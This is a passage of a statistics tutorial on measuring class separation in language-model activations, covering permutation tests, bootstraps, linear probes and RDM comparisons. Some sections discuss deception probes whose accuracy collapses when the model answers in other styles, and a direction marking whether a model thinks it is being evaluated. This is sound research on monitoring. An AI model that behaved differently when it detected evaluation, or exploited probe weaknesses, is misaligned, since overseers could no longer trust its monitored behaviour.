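PRIMER-e works through a study with four samples of seabed animals from each of three sites, B, C and D. The mean ranks are 22.7 within sites and 37.5 between them, which gives *R* = 0.45, and none of 999 relabellings produced a value as large. When the sites were tested in pairs, *R* was 0.54 for B and D and 0.57 for C and D. It was only 0.23 for B and C, and 12% of the relabellings of that pair gave a value at least as large. The significant overall result therefore came from the difference between site D and the other two. A study of several prompt classes that tested only the overall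 gap could likewise suggest that all the classes differ when only one differs from the rest.

According to PRIMER-e, the size of *R* matters at least as much as its *p*-value, because with many samples *R* can be significantly above zero and still negligible. This is a bigger concern with language models, where a researcher can often collect thousands of prompts easily. With enough prompts, almost any systematic difference between two collections becomes statistically significant.

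### Tests that react to unequal spread

A result can be significant because the two classes differ in spread, even if they have the same centroid. Suppose that one class is more spread out than the other, and that the layer has so many units that distances within each class and between the classes hardly vary. The distances within the tight class are then the smallest, the between-class distances come next, and those within the loose class are the largest. With 40 tight and 10 loose items, *R* is 0.89, because most within-class pairs come from the tight class, and with the class sizes swapped it is −0.89.

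Anderson and Walsh (2012), in *How does heterogeneity of multivariate dispersions affect ANOSIM, PERMANOVA, and the Mantel test?*, simulated groups with increasingly different spreads while varying the sample sizes, the number of variables, the correlations and the shape of the distributions. ANOSIM and the Mantel test responded to spread much more than PERMANOVA did, and ANOSIM was usually the most sensitive. The Mantel test correlates two distance matrices, while PERMANOVA compares the squared distances within groups with those in the whole sample, much as analysis of variance does.

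PRIMER-e's *Multivariate Behrens-Fisher problem* reports the detailed results, which were published in 2013. ANOSIM can give a significant result when groups differ in location, spread or shape (the correlations between variables). PERMANOVA was unaffected by unequal spread when the groups were the same size. When group sizes differed, it produced too many false positives if the smaller group was more spread out, and missed real differences if the larger group was more spread out.

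If the researcher pools all within-class pairs, the permutation test of the class gap gives the same *p*-value as a Mantel test between the RDM and a table that marks which pairs share a class. If the classes are also equal in size and the RDM contains squared distances, PERMANOVA gives the same *p*-value too, provided the researcher enters the square roots of those distances, because PERMANOVA squares its input. Correlation distance counts as a squared distance here, but with this measure a more spread-out class has a shorter centroid, so even this version of the test can respond to spread.

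Unequal class sizes can make the relabelling test unreliable, even with squared Euclidean distance and equally weighted classes. Suppose 10 harmful and 40 harmless prompts have the same true centroid in a layer of many similar units, but the harmful prompts have three times the variance. Sampling error then moves the class gap almost twice as far from zero as relabelling does, because relabelling spreads the more variable prompts over both classes. As a result, the test gives a significant result too often, or too rarely if the class sizes are reversed.

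Equal class sizes avoid most of this. A researcher can also test the spread separately with vegan's *betadisper*, which measures each item's distance to the centroid of its class and compares these distances between classes. If the spreads differ and the class sizes are unequal, the simplest remedy is to draw a random subset of the larger class. For studies that can't spare the items, *Some solutions to the multivariate Behrens-Fisher problem for dissimilarity-based analyses* proposes a modified PERMANOVA.

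### The bootstrap over items

A permutation test shows whether chance could explain a gap, but not how precisely the study has measured it. For that, a researcher can use a bootstrap, which treats the sampled items as a stand-in for the full class and draws new samples from them:

1. From each class, draw as many items as it contains, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
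2. Collect the distances among the drawn items, dropping the zero distances between copies of the same item.
3. Compute the class gap.
4. Repeat many times, for example 10,000. The standard deviation of the resulting gaps is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

One draw from the six items might be A1, A1 and A3 with B1, B2 and B2. Without the two zero distances between copies, the within-class means are 0.25 and 0.30, the between-class mean is 0.47, and the gap is 0.20. Keeping the zeros would lower the within-class means to 0.17 and 0.20 and raise the gap to 0.29. On average, keeping them has the same effect as including the diagonal. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* also drops the zeros, and its simulations show that the bootstrap then gives a good estimate of how much results vary from one set of items to another.

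Three items per class are too few for this method. In about a fifth of the draws, one class would consist of three copies of the same item, leaving no within-class distance to measure. The simulations measured how well a model predicts an RDM; they did not measure a class gap. In them, the estimated variance was accurate with about 40 or more items. With fewer, it was too large, so the intervals were wider than necessary.

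A standard error computed over pairs can be much too small. Suppose that one normally distributed unit determines the squared Euclidean distances, and that two classes of 100 items have means one standard deviation apart. The class gap is about 1.0 and its true standard error is 0.28, but treating the pairs as independent gives 0.05. A researcher who used the smaller figure to compare this gap with a gap of 1.2 in another layer would conclude that the gaps clearly differ when they may not. The comparison should instead use the same drawn items for both layers in each repetition and record the difference between their gaps.

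The bootstrap, like the permutation test, draws requests if the study includes rewordings and matched pairs if it includes partners. It is a poor substitute for the permutation test when the true gap is close to zero, because the estimated gap then has a lopsided distribution that resampling does not reproduce well.

### Claims about more than one network

Everything so far applies to a single network with fixed weights. Supporting a claim about networks trained in a certain way requires several networks, usually trained from different random starting weights. Each network then supplies one class gap. Unlike pairs of items, these gaps are independent, except that they are measured on the same items.

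Brain researchers face the same situation with people in place of networks. Nili and colleagues compared tests for the exemplar discriminability index, which compares the distances between responses to different pictures with the distances between responses to the same picture. Each person sees every picture on two occasions, and every distance is measured between a response from one occasion and a response from the other. Most studies compute one index per person and use a *t*-test to check whether the average is above zero.

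The index does not strictly meet the assumptions of this *t*-test. With *N* pictures, it is the average of *N*(*N* − 1) distances minus the average of *N* distances, and distances tend to have skewed distributions, so the index may not be normally distributed when there is no true effect. Nili and colleagues simulated many such cases and found the departures too small to raise the rate of false positives. They also shuffled the picture labels in real fMRI data from 17 people. The *t*-test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses ranks instead of values, and tests based on random relabelling all gave false positives in about 5% of cases, as intended.

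They compared the tests' power by applying each one to six brain regions and seven sets of pictures, or 42 combinations. They counted a result only if *p* was below 0.001, a threshold that *Correction* (Nili, Walther and colleagues, 2021) added to the published figure. The choice of test made less difference than the choice of distance. Measures that corrected for correlated noise between voxels, such as Mahalanobis distance, detected almost three times as many effects as those that did not. Correcting for noise brings no such gain in networks with fixed weights, but the result on validity still applies to them. A *t*-test is sound across 17 people or 17 networks, but not across thousands of pairs.

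When the class gap estimates a squared distance between centroids, a significant average across networks shows only that some of them have a gap, so a paper should list the gap of each network. The true distance can't be negative, so its average is zero only if it is zero in every network. Nili and colleagues make the same point about the true, noise-free index in people. With only five networks, the signed-rank test can't give a one-sided *p*-value below 1/32, or about 0.03. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* requires at least 12 people before it runs the test.

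Testing across networks also does not account for the choice of prompts. All the networks receive the same prompts, so a peculiarity of those prompts can produce the same gap in each network. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* reports a simulation in which two models predicted brain responses equally well over 1,000 stimuli, but each simulated experiment used only a small sample of them. Tests that allowed for differences between people but not between stimuli often found one model better. The false positive rate grew with the number of people and reached 60% with 40. Similarly, adding networks while keeping the prompts fixed makes a result more certain for those prompts, but not for harmful prompts in general.

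If the claim covers both new items and new networks, the researcher has to resample both. The obvious method draws networks and items at random in each repetition, but it overestimates the variance. Part of the variation comes from interactions, when particular items lie unusually far apart in particular networks, and this part enters the estimate three times instead of once. The paper's correction combines three bootstraps:

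variance = 2 × (variance from resampling networks + variance from resampling items) − variance from resampling both

Suppose that, in units of 0.0001, networks contribute a variance of 1, items 4 and interactions 2, for a true total of 7. Resampling networks alone gives 1 + 2 = 3, and resampling items alone gives 4 + 2 = 6. Resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.033 for the class gap. The formula gives 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.026. In the simulations, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli. With only a few networks, the bootstrap underestimates the variance they contribute, by 20% if there are five. Multiplying that part by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of networks, corrects this.

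### Correcting for many layers

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a study that tests all 32 layers of a model has a threshold of 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. Small studies can't produce a *p*-value that low. PRIMER-e gives an example with three sites and four samples per site, where the smallest possible *p*-value is above even 0.05/3. With two classes of equal size, testing 32 layers requires at least seven items per class. The test also needs enough relabellings. With 999, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.001, which is low enough for 32 layers but not for 96 combinations of layer and token.

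Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary, because it ignores the similarity of neighbouring layers. A permutation test can account for it. In each repetition, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels to every layer, divides each layer's gap by the standard deviation of its shuffled gaps, and keeps only the largest value. Without the division, layers with large distances would usually supply that value. A layer's corrected *p*-value depends on how often the largest value equals or exceeds the layer's true gap divided by the same standard deviation. With six items per class, the corrected *p* can then be as low as 1/462, or about 0.002, however many layers the study includes.

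### A model results line

The following line, with invented numbers, gives a reader what is necessary to judge a class gap:

> We measured correlation distances between activations at layer 16 of 32 and the last instruction token, both fixed in advance. We used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, each a different request, with similar lengths and formats in both classes. The mean within-class distance was 0.35 for harmful prompts (standard deviation over 4,950 pairs 0.09) and 0.25 for harmless ones (0.07). The mean between-class distance was 0.50 (standard deviation over 10,000 pairs 0.08). With classes weighted equally and self-distances excluded, the class gap was 0.20 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.23, from 10,000 bootstrap samples of prompts). A label permutation test over prompts, with 9,999 relabellings, gave *p* = 0.0001. All results are from one network.

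If the researcher had searched all 32 layers, they would have to report the search, the corrected *p*-value, and a gap measured on prompts not used in the search. For a claim about a training method, they would report the number of networks, the gap in each, and an interval from resampling both networks and prompts.

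## When a class gap shows that classes are separable

The statement that a network "separates" two classes can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The class averages differ | A class gap and a label permutation test |
| The classes do not overlap | A boundary of any shape, possibly curved, that classifies new items correctly |
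| A linear boundary divides the classes | A linear probe that classifies new items correctly |
| The network uses the distinction | An experiment that alters the activations and changes the output |

A class gap estimates the squared distance between the class centroids, so it directly supports only the claim that the class averages differ. Linear separability implies a gap, at least with squared Euclidean distance. If a flat boundary divides two full classes without error, each centroid lies on its own side, so the centroids can't coincide. But a gap doesn't imply separability, because the centroids can differ even when the classes overlap heavily.

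### Two opposite cases

Suppose a layer has 4,096 units and the activations for each of two classes are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The class centroids are 6 apart. Each unit contributes twice its variance, or 2, to the expected squared distance between two items of the same class, so within-class squared distances average 8,192. Between-class squared distances also include the squared distance between the centroids, which is 36, so they average 8,228.

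The classes hardly overlap, even though the average between-class and within-class distances differ by only 0.4%. Individual distances have a standard deviation of about 181, so a random between-class pair is more distant than a random within-class pair only about 56% of the time, and a coloured plot of the RDM would show no blocks. The best linear boundary crosses the line joining the centroids at its midpoint and at a right angle. An item falls on the wrong side only if it lies more than three standard deviations from its own centroid in the direction of the other, which is true of 0.13% of items.

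In the opposite case, the centroids are 2 apart and nearly all the variation lies along the line joining them, with a standard deviation of 2. Squared Euclidean distances average 8 within classes and 12 between classes. The between-class average is 50% larger, but the boundary is only half a standard deviation from each centroid, so 31% of items fall on the wrong side. A curved boundary would do no better, because both classes are normally distributed and differ only in their centroids.

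| | Round classes | Stretched classes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between centroids | 6 | 2 |
| Mean within-class distance | 8,192 | 8 |
| Mean between-class distance | 8,228 | 12 |
| Class gap | 36 | 4 |
| Ratio of between-class to within-class mean | 1.004 | 1.5 |
| Random between-class pair is the more distant | 56% | 57% |
| Error of the best linear boundary | 0.13% | 31% |

A statistical test doesn't reveal the difference either. With 100 items per class, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 for the round classes and 1.1 for the stretched ones, so both gaps are clearly above zero.

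### Spread, dimension and number of items

For classes like these, the error depends on the distance δ between the centroids and the standard deviation *s* along the line joining them:

error = Φ(−δ / 2*s*)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The formula gives Φ(−3) for the round classes and Φ(−0.5) for the stretched ones. The class gap gives δ² but not *s*. Multiplying every activation in the stretched case by 3 would raise its gap from 4 to 36, the same as for the round classes, but the error would still be 31%.

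Normalised summaries don't give *s* because they compare the gap with the variation in all directions together. Only variation across the boundary causes errors, so two classes can vary widely along the boundary and still be perfectly separable. The share of the variance that lies between the centroids is 0.2% for the round classes and 20% for the stretched ones, even though the round classes are more separable.

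The direction that best separates two classes can differ from the line between their centroids. Suppose that the stretched classes vary along unit 1, and that a second unit has the same mean in both classes and a standard deviation of 2. On its own, unit 2 doesn't help distinguish the classes. But if it tracks unit 1 so closely that the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.5, subtracting it from unit 1 removes most of the variation while leaving the class gap at 4. The error drops from 31% to about 2%. The Mahalanobis distance between the centroids would reflect this improvement.

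Adding units that don't distinguish the classes increases the distances but doesn't change the best boundary. In a layer of ten units, the round classes would have a within-class mean of 20 and a between-class mean of 56, which looks far more convincing than 8,192 and 8,228 in the layer of 4,096. The gap is 36 in both layers, and the best boundary makes the same number of errors. The other 4,086 units add the same amount to both means and make individual distances noisier, but a linear boundary can give them zero weight.

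To separate the classes, however, a classifier has to estimate the right direction from a limited number of items. For the round classes, a classifier that uses the centroids of the sampled items has an error on new items of about 27% with 10 items per class, 5% with 100 and 0.3% with 1,000. A poor result from a small study may therefore mean that the direction was hard to estimate, not that the classes overlap.

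Small samples can also make inseparable classes look separable. In a layer of 4,096 units, a flat boundary can divide up to 4,097 items according to any labels, even random ones, unless the items are specially aligned. Random labels are almost always separable until the number of items approaches twice the number of units, or about 8,200. If a classifier trained on 200 prompts divides those same prompts perfectly, the result is therefore not evidence that the classes are separable.

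Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, took part of this problem into account. They tested whether a flat boundary could divide the activations for scientific abstracts from different fields in 11 language models. They excluded economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts each, because some of the models have more than 4,000 units per layer and any two sets that small would have been separable. This cut-off is still low for their widest model, which has 5,120 units per layer, because two fields with 4,000 abstracts each would almost certainly be separable even with random labels. Larger fields give a stronger test, and the study used up to 20,000 abstracts per field. Most pairs of fields were perfectly separable in the later layers, but computer science and electrical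 engineering usually were not.

### Separable classes without a gap

The class gap can also be zero when the classes don't overlap. The standard example is the XOR arrangement, named after the logical operation "one or the other but not both". Class A has tight clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B has tight clusters at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With many items, half of the within-class pairs lie in the same cluster, at a squared distance of about 0, and half lie in opposite corners, at a squared distance of 8, so the within-class mean is 4. Every between-class pair lies in neighbouring corners, also at a squared distance of 4, so the class gap is zero.

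An ellipse drawn around the two A clusters and passing between the B clusters separates the classes perfectly. The best straight line cuts off one of the four clusters and misclassifies 25% of the items. A linear probe trained in the usual way would do worse. When two classes of equal size have the same centroid, logistic regression, the most common kind of linear probe, fits best with zero weight on every unit, so it performs at chance.

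A later layer can create a class gap that an earlier layer lacks. If a unit in the later layer multiplies the earlier layer's two activations, its output is 1 for every A item and −1 for every B item. The classes are then linearly separable and have a class gap of 4 in that unit alone, although the later layer has received no new information about them.

### Comparing whole distributions of distances

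In the XOR arrangement, within-class distances are 0 or 8 and between-class distances are always 4, so their distributions differ even though their averages are equal. *Data Separability for Neural Network Classifiers* (Guan, Loew and Ko, 2020) proposes a distance-based separability index that measures this kind of difference. For each class, it compares the distributions of within-class and between-class distances using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of the two sets that lie below it. The index averages these statistics over the classes and ranges from 0 to 1.

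In the XOR arrangement, half of the within-class distances and none of the between-class distances are below a cut-off of 2. No other cut-off gives a larger difference between the two fractions, so the index is 0.5. For the six items in classes A and B from the worked matrix, the index is 1 because every between-class distance is larger than every within-class distance.

Guan and Loew (2021) prove in *A Novel Intrinsic Measure of Data Separability* that, with unlimited data, the distributions of within-class and between-class distances are identical if and only if the two classes have the same distribution. An index clearly above zero therefore shows that the classes differ in some way. Classes can differ even when the class gap is zero. But the difference may be in spread instead of location, and the theorem doesn't show how well a boundary would divide the classes.

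Guan and colleagues computed the index for six artificial data sets with 1,000 points per class. They also computed the errors of a linear classifier and of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the class of the point closest to it. They report one minus the index, but the table shows the index itself.

| Arrangement of the two classes | Separability index | Linear error | Nearest-neighbour error |
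|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed at random | 0.006 | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Interleaved spirals | 0.047 | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| XOR | 0.225 | 48.7% | 1.9% |
| Two crescents | 0.357 | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| One class surrounding the other | 0.455 | 45.8% | 0.0% |
| Two distant clusters | 0.973 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The index is almost as low for the spirals as for random mixing, even though the spirals don't overlap. It is higher for the surrounded class than for the crescents, even though a line separates the crescents much better. Unless the index is near 1, a high value therefore implies neither that the classes are free of overlap nor that a linear boundary separates them.

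The index for linearly separable data is usually below 1, as Guan and colleagues note. For example, if two classes form long parallel strips, items at opposite ends of one strip can be farther apart than neighbours on different strips. In 4,096 dimensions, the index is only about 0.08 for the round classes, which have an error of 0.13%, and about 0.11 for the stretched classes, which have an error of 31%.

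Their results for a small trained network also suggest caution when comparing layers. Its final output always had a higher index than its input, but some hidden layers had a lower one. They suspect the number of units caused this, because the network expanded two inputs to 16 and then 32 units before narrowing again. A drop in class separation between layers of different widths may therefore not mean that the network has mixed the classes.

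### What similarity measures imply about decoding

Distances and linear readouts are closely related, but the known results are about comparing two networks. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove several of them in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. One concerns centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same items, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a researcher assigns a random target number to every item and fits a linear readout of these targets to each layer, with a penalty on large weights. To measure how well the two readouts agree, the researcher multiplies their predictions for each item and sums the products. The average of this sum over random targets, rescaled so that identical layers score 1, equals linear CKA. With a different penalty, the calculation gives a measure based on canonical correlation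 analysis, another popular way to compare layers.

They also examined Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activation vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. If this distance is small, the readouts from the two layers must agree closely on average. The reverse holds only when the difference between the layers is confined to a few dimensions. Otherwise, two layers can support similar readouts but have clearly different shapes.

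These theorems describe an average over every possible target, and a class label is just one target, so they do not make a class gap a measure of decoding. For example, suppose we take 100 items from each of the round classes and make a second layer by moving one class so that the centroids coincide. The CKA between the two layers is above 0.999, but the best boundary misclassifies 0.13% of items in the original layer, while no boundary beats guessing in the altered one. For questions about a particular class, the framework of Harvey and colleagues can also compare the readouts for a single fixed target. Their proofs cover linear regression, and they leave the extension to classifiers for later work.

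### Testing separability with a linear probe

The direct test of a linear boundary is to train a linear probe on some items and score it on others. The researcher divides the items into three parts, keeping all the wordings of a request in the same part. The researcher trains the probe on the first part, uses the second to choose the layer and the penalty on large weights, and computes a single final score on the third. The size of the third part limits how low an error rate the researcher can claim. A probe that makes no errors on 100 test items could still have a true error rate of about 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.3% takes 1,000 test items without an error.

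Retraining the probe on shuffled labels checks the procedure. With two equal classes, its accuracy on held-out items should be close to 50%, and repeating the shuffle many times shows how much that accuracy varies by chance. As in a permutation test, the shuffle has to respect the design. Suppose different wordings of the same request have ended up in both the training and test sets. If the researcher shuffles labels prompt by prompt, the wordings get unrelated labels, so the probe scores about 50% and the leak goes undetected. If the researcher shuffles labels by request, so that all wordings of a request share a label, a probe that has memorised requests will score well above 50%, which exposes the leak.

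Held-out accuracy can also be high simply because a network has many units. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ask whether a successful probe shows that a network has organised its activations around a property. They simulated inputs determined by two hidden numbers and passed them through a small network. Even when the network was untrained, a linear readout of about 100 units recovered both numbers almost perfectly. Classical theory predicts this, because a linear combination of enough random nonlinear features can closely approximate almost any smooth function of the input. Random units can even make XOR classes linearly separable.

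Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also measured the reverse, how much of the variance in the activations the two hidden numbers explained. With 1,024 units, they explained about 20% in the untrained network, 78% in a trained one and 99% in one trained with a penalty on large weights, although the hidden numbers could be read out almost perfectly from all three. With class labels in place of the hidden numbers, this reverse measure is the share of variance between the centroids, which is closely related to the class separation index. A probe and a class gap thus measure different things and neither can replace the other, but both need the same untrained baseline.

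### Test sets from a different source

A probe can also learn a confound that the training and test items share. Testing the probe on items from another source, with a different style or format, checks for this.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At each layer, they averaged the differences between the paired activations to get the direction that joins the centroids of the two kinds of prompt. They then scored ordinary conversations and questions from MASK, a test of honesty, by how far their activations lay along that direction. None of the 16 pairs came from either source.

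In each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) exceeded 0.7 in the best layer, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An AUROC of 0.7 leaves a lot of overlap between the two kinds of prompt, although the paper describes them as linearly separable. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would misclassify about 36% of prompts, more than in the stretched case.

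Several layers also had an AUROC below 0.5, especially in the Olmo models. In those layers the direction ranked the prompts in reverse, so the contrast between a user and an evaluator in the 16 pairs did not generalize to real conversations and benchmark questions. In Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in later ones. At the last token of a prompt, early layers mostly reflect the final few words, so the high AUROC may come from differences in how prompts end in the two collections.

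Heidari and colleagues used a random direction as a control instead of shuffled labels. This shows that an arbitrary direction would not have separated the prompts as well. Leakage was not a concern because the direction they tested came from separate prompts. However, the control can't rule out that the separation comes from a difference in format between conversations and benchmark questions.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) shows that a probe's nearly perfect score can fall far when the model answers in a different style. The study used four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and 1,000 factual questions. A system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation, told the model to answer either honestly or falsely. Probes on the last token of the answer reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out examples. Kumar then told the models to answer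 in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a robot, and applied the same probes.

| Model | Held-out examples | Mean over eight new styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the mean on the other four to 0.983 for the largest model. Kumar attributes the collapse to narrow training data, but the choice of layer seems to have mattered more. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and this change raised the mean on the same four styles from 0.485 to 0.921 for the probe trained without any styles. The extra training data added only 0.062. A layer that does well on ordinary held-out items may therefore be a poor choice for new styles, and researchers who expect a shift should choose the layer using shifted validation data.

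It is also unclear whether the probes detected deception. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite being instructed to lie. The probes for the 4B and 27B models separated these answers from honest ones just as well as they separated real lies from honest answers, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. They may have detected the instruction to lie, which was still in the model's context when it finished its answer. Scoring such mismatched examples separately is a simple check that also works for class gaps.

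Kumar also rejects the idea that a single direction encodes deception, partly because the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, gave an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80. But an ordinary linear probe, which also scores items along a single direction, was almost perfect. The classes were therefore separable along one direction, but not the direction of greatest variation, as with the round classes. Better evidence against a single deception direction comes from testing probes on other kinds of deception. In the 27B model, the probe trained on false answers scored 0.460 on role-played deception and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, although probes trained on those data reached 1.00. Because 0.147 is far below the chance value of 0.5, the two classes in that last test still differ strongly along the probe's direction, but in the opposite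 order.

A low score on a new test set is therefore not enough to conclude that the network lacks the distinction. Training a fresh probe on part of the new data shows whether the information is still available in another direction. If that probe also scores low, the new data may be less informative about the property. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the share of variance that probes explained in two hidden quantities fell from 64% to 40% and 34% when the data changed. The paper points out that raw scores don't show whether the representation got worse or the new inputs contained less information about the quantities. Estimating how well any method could predict the property from the inputs helps to decide between these explanations.

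### Whether the network uses the distinction

Neither distances nor probes show that later layers use a distinction. A larger class gap also may not mean that a property matters more for the network's output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several equally important properties, to test whether networks devote more of their activity to the properties that matter most for their output.

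In the simplest experiment, a network was trained to report two properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard property was whether the sum of four others was odd, which extends XOR from two inputs to four. The odd and even cases have the same centroid in the input space, so their class gap there is zero. The trained network reported both properties without error on new inputs. Its output layer was linear, so a flat boundary must have separated the two classes of each property in the layer just before it.

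But the easy property explained far more of the variance in that layer. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the two directions of greatest variation, the items formed two clusters that matched the easy property, and the hard one was almost invisible. A class gap would show the same imbalance. If the centroids were 4 apart for the easy property and 1 apart for the hard one, the gaps would be 16 and 1, even though the network output both properties without error.

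They then changed the activations to check that the network used both properties. For each property, they took the difference between the expected activations with and without it, and added or subtracted multiples of this vector. Moving along the easy property's vector could reverse the network's easy answer for every item without changing any hard answers. Moving along the hard property's vector reversed only the hard answers, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the hard answers also took a much smaller change than reversing the easy ones, so the less prominent direction had the greater effect per unit of distance.

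Part of the imbalance arose because the network learned the easy property first. Training it on the hard property beforehand narrowed the imbalance but did not remove it. Properties present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, although accuracy was again perfect for both. In transformers, properties that came earlier in the output generally explained more variance than those that came later.

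The bias towards easy properties is common but not universal. Image networks without residual connections (which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged) represented colour, the easiest property to learn, most strongly. In one experiment, networks with these connections represented shape, the hardest property, most strongly. Some combinations of training settings also produced a slight bias towards the hard property in the simple network. A researcher therefore can't correct a class gap by applying a fixed adjustment for easy properties. All these networks were small and trained on artificial tasks, so the size of the bias in a large language model is unknown. The bias is still a reason not to rank properties by their class gaps.

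A large gap does not necessarily affect the output. The dominant units of XLNet and GPT-2 hardly affected it. Only an intervention can show whether a gap has an effect, and the result depends on what the researcher measures. Heidari and colleagues added their evaluation direction to the activations of four models while the models were answering. Another language model rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested. Pushing the activations towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model.

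Without the intervention, however, prompts that lay further towards the evaluation side were hardly more likely to produce such answers. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every layer of all six models, and in four of them its peak was no higher than for random directions. At least 93.9% of each model's answers had a rating of 0, so there was little variation to predict. The direction can influence what the models write when a researcher amplifies it, but this doesn't show that they normally rely on it. To test that, a researcher would remove the difference between the classes from the activations, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the models began to treat tests and ordinary conversations alike.

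## Comparing class structure with a hypothesis, another layer or another model

A class gap describes one layer of one network. Researchers correlate two whole RDMs to test whether two layers or models arrange the same items similarly, or whether a layer fits a hypothesis. This second-order comparison has well-known pitfalls, some of which also affect class gaps.

### Correlating two matrices

The comparison takes four steps:

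1. Give both networks the same items and compute an RDM for each, with the items in the same order.
2. List the distances above the diagonal of each matrix, its upper triangle. This counts every pair once and leaves out the self-distances.
3. Correlate the two lists.
4. Test the correlation by shuffling the items of one matrix, so that each row moves together with its column, and recomputing the correlation each time.

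The table shows four of the items from the six-item example, with invented distances for a second layer.

| Pair | A1–A2 | A1–B1 | A1–B2 | A2–B1 | A2–B2 | B1–B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Second layer | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The Pearson correlation between the rows is 0.95. The Spearman correlation is 0.99, because the layers order the pairs almost identically even though the second layer spreads them unevenly. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) uses the common combination of correlation distance within each model and Spearman correlation between models.

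Four items have only 24 possible orders, so the *p*-value can't fall below about 0.04. Shuffling the six distances instead of the items would allow 720 orders and give *p*-values that are too small, for the same reason as in a test of the class gap.

### Using the classes as a reference

One of the two matrices can come from a hypothesis instead of a network. The simplest reference RDM has a 0 for every pair of items from the same class and a 1 for every other pair. The Pearson correlation between a layer's RDM and this reference is

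*r* = class gap × √[*p*(1 − *p*)] / *s*

where *p* is the share of pairs that are between-class and *s* is the standard deviation of all the distances. In the six-item example, the gap is 0.20, *p* is 9/15 and *s* is 0.112, so *r* is 0.87. The correlation is therefore the class gap rescaled by the spread of the distances, and it adds no independent evidence that the classes differ. The gap in this formula pools all within-class pairs, so unequal class sizes can distort the correlation just as they distort a pooled gap.

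Like ANOSIM's *R*, the correlation hides the size of the gap. For the animals and vehicles it is 0.96, only slightly higher than 0.87.

The correlation also depends on the number of classes. Suppose that within-class distances average 0.3 and between-class distances 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. With many items per class, the Pearson correlation is 0.89 for two equal classes, 0.80 for eight and 0.37 for a hundred, because within-class pairs become rarer. Spearman correlation cannot reach 1 when the measured distances have no ties, because the reference contains only two values. For a large matrix, it then equals ANOSIM's *R* multiplied by √[3*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the proportion of pairs that are within-class. Perfect separation (*R* = 1) therefore gives only 0.87 for two equal classes and 0.57 for eight.

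### Locating the layer that separates eight patterns

Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, used such a reference to find where language models represent abstract patterns. Eight open-weight models had to complete sequences of words arranged in patterns such as ABBACDDC. There were 400 sequences, 50 for each of eight patterns, and the words varied between sequences. The reference was a 400 × 400 matrix with eight blocks of zeros along the diagonal and ones everywhere else.

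In every model, the Pearson correlation with the reference was negligible in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. On average, the peak was 47.5% of the way through the model. Models with a higher peak tended to solve more sequences, with a correlation of 0.71 between peak height and accuracy.

Eight models are too few to measure that relationship well. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.94 for a correlation of 0.71. The correlation may also mostly reflect differences between large and small models, because the three models with about 70 billion parameters solved 75–82% of the sequences, while the other five, with 2 to 27 billion, solved less than 40%.

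Part of the block structure could come from the number of different words in a sequence, which is a simpler property than the pattern. AAABAAAB contains two different words, for example, and ABCDEEDC contains five. A layer in which the distance was 0 between sequences with the same number of different words and 1 otherwise would correlate with the reference at 0.60, even though the distance between ABBACDDC and ABCDDCBA would be 0. A second reference RDM based on the number of different words would show how much the pattern itself adds.

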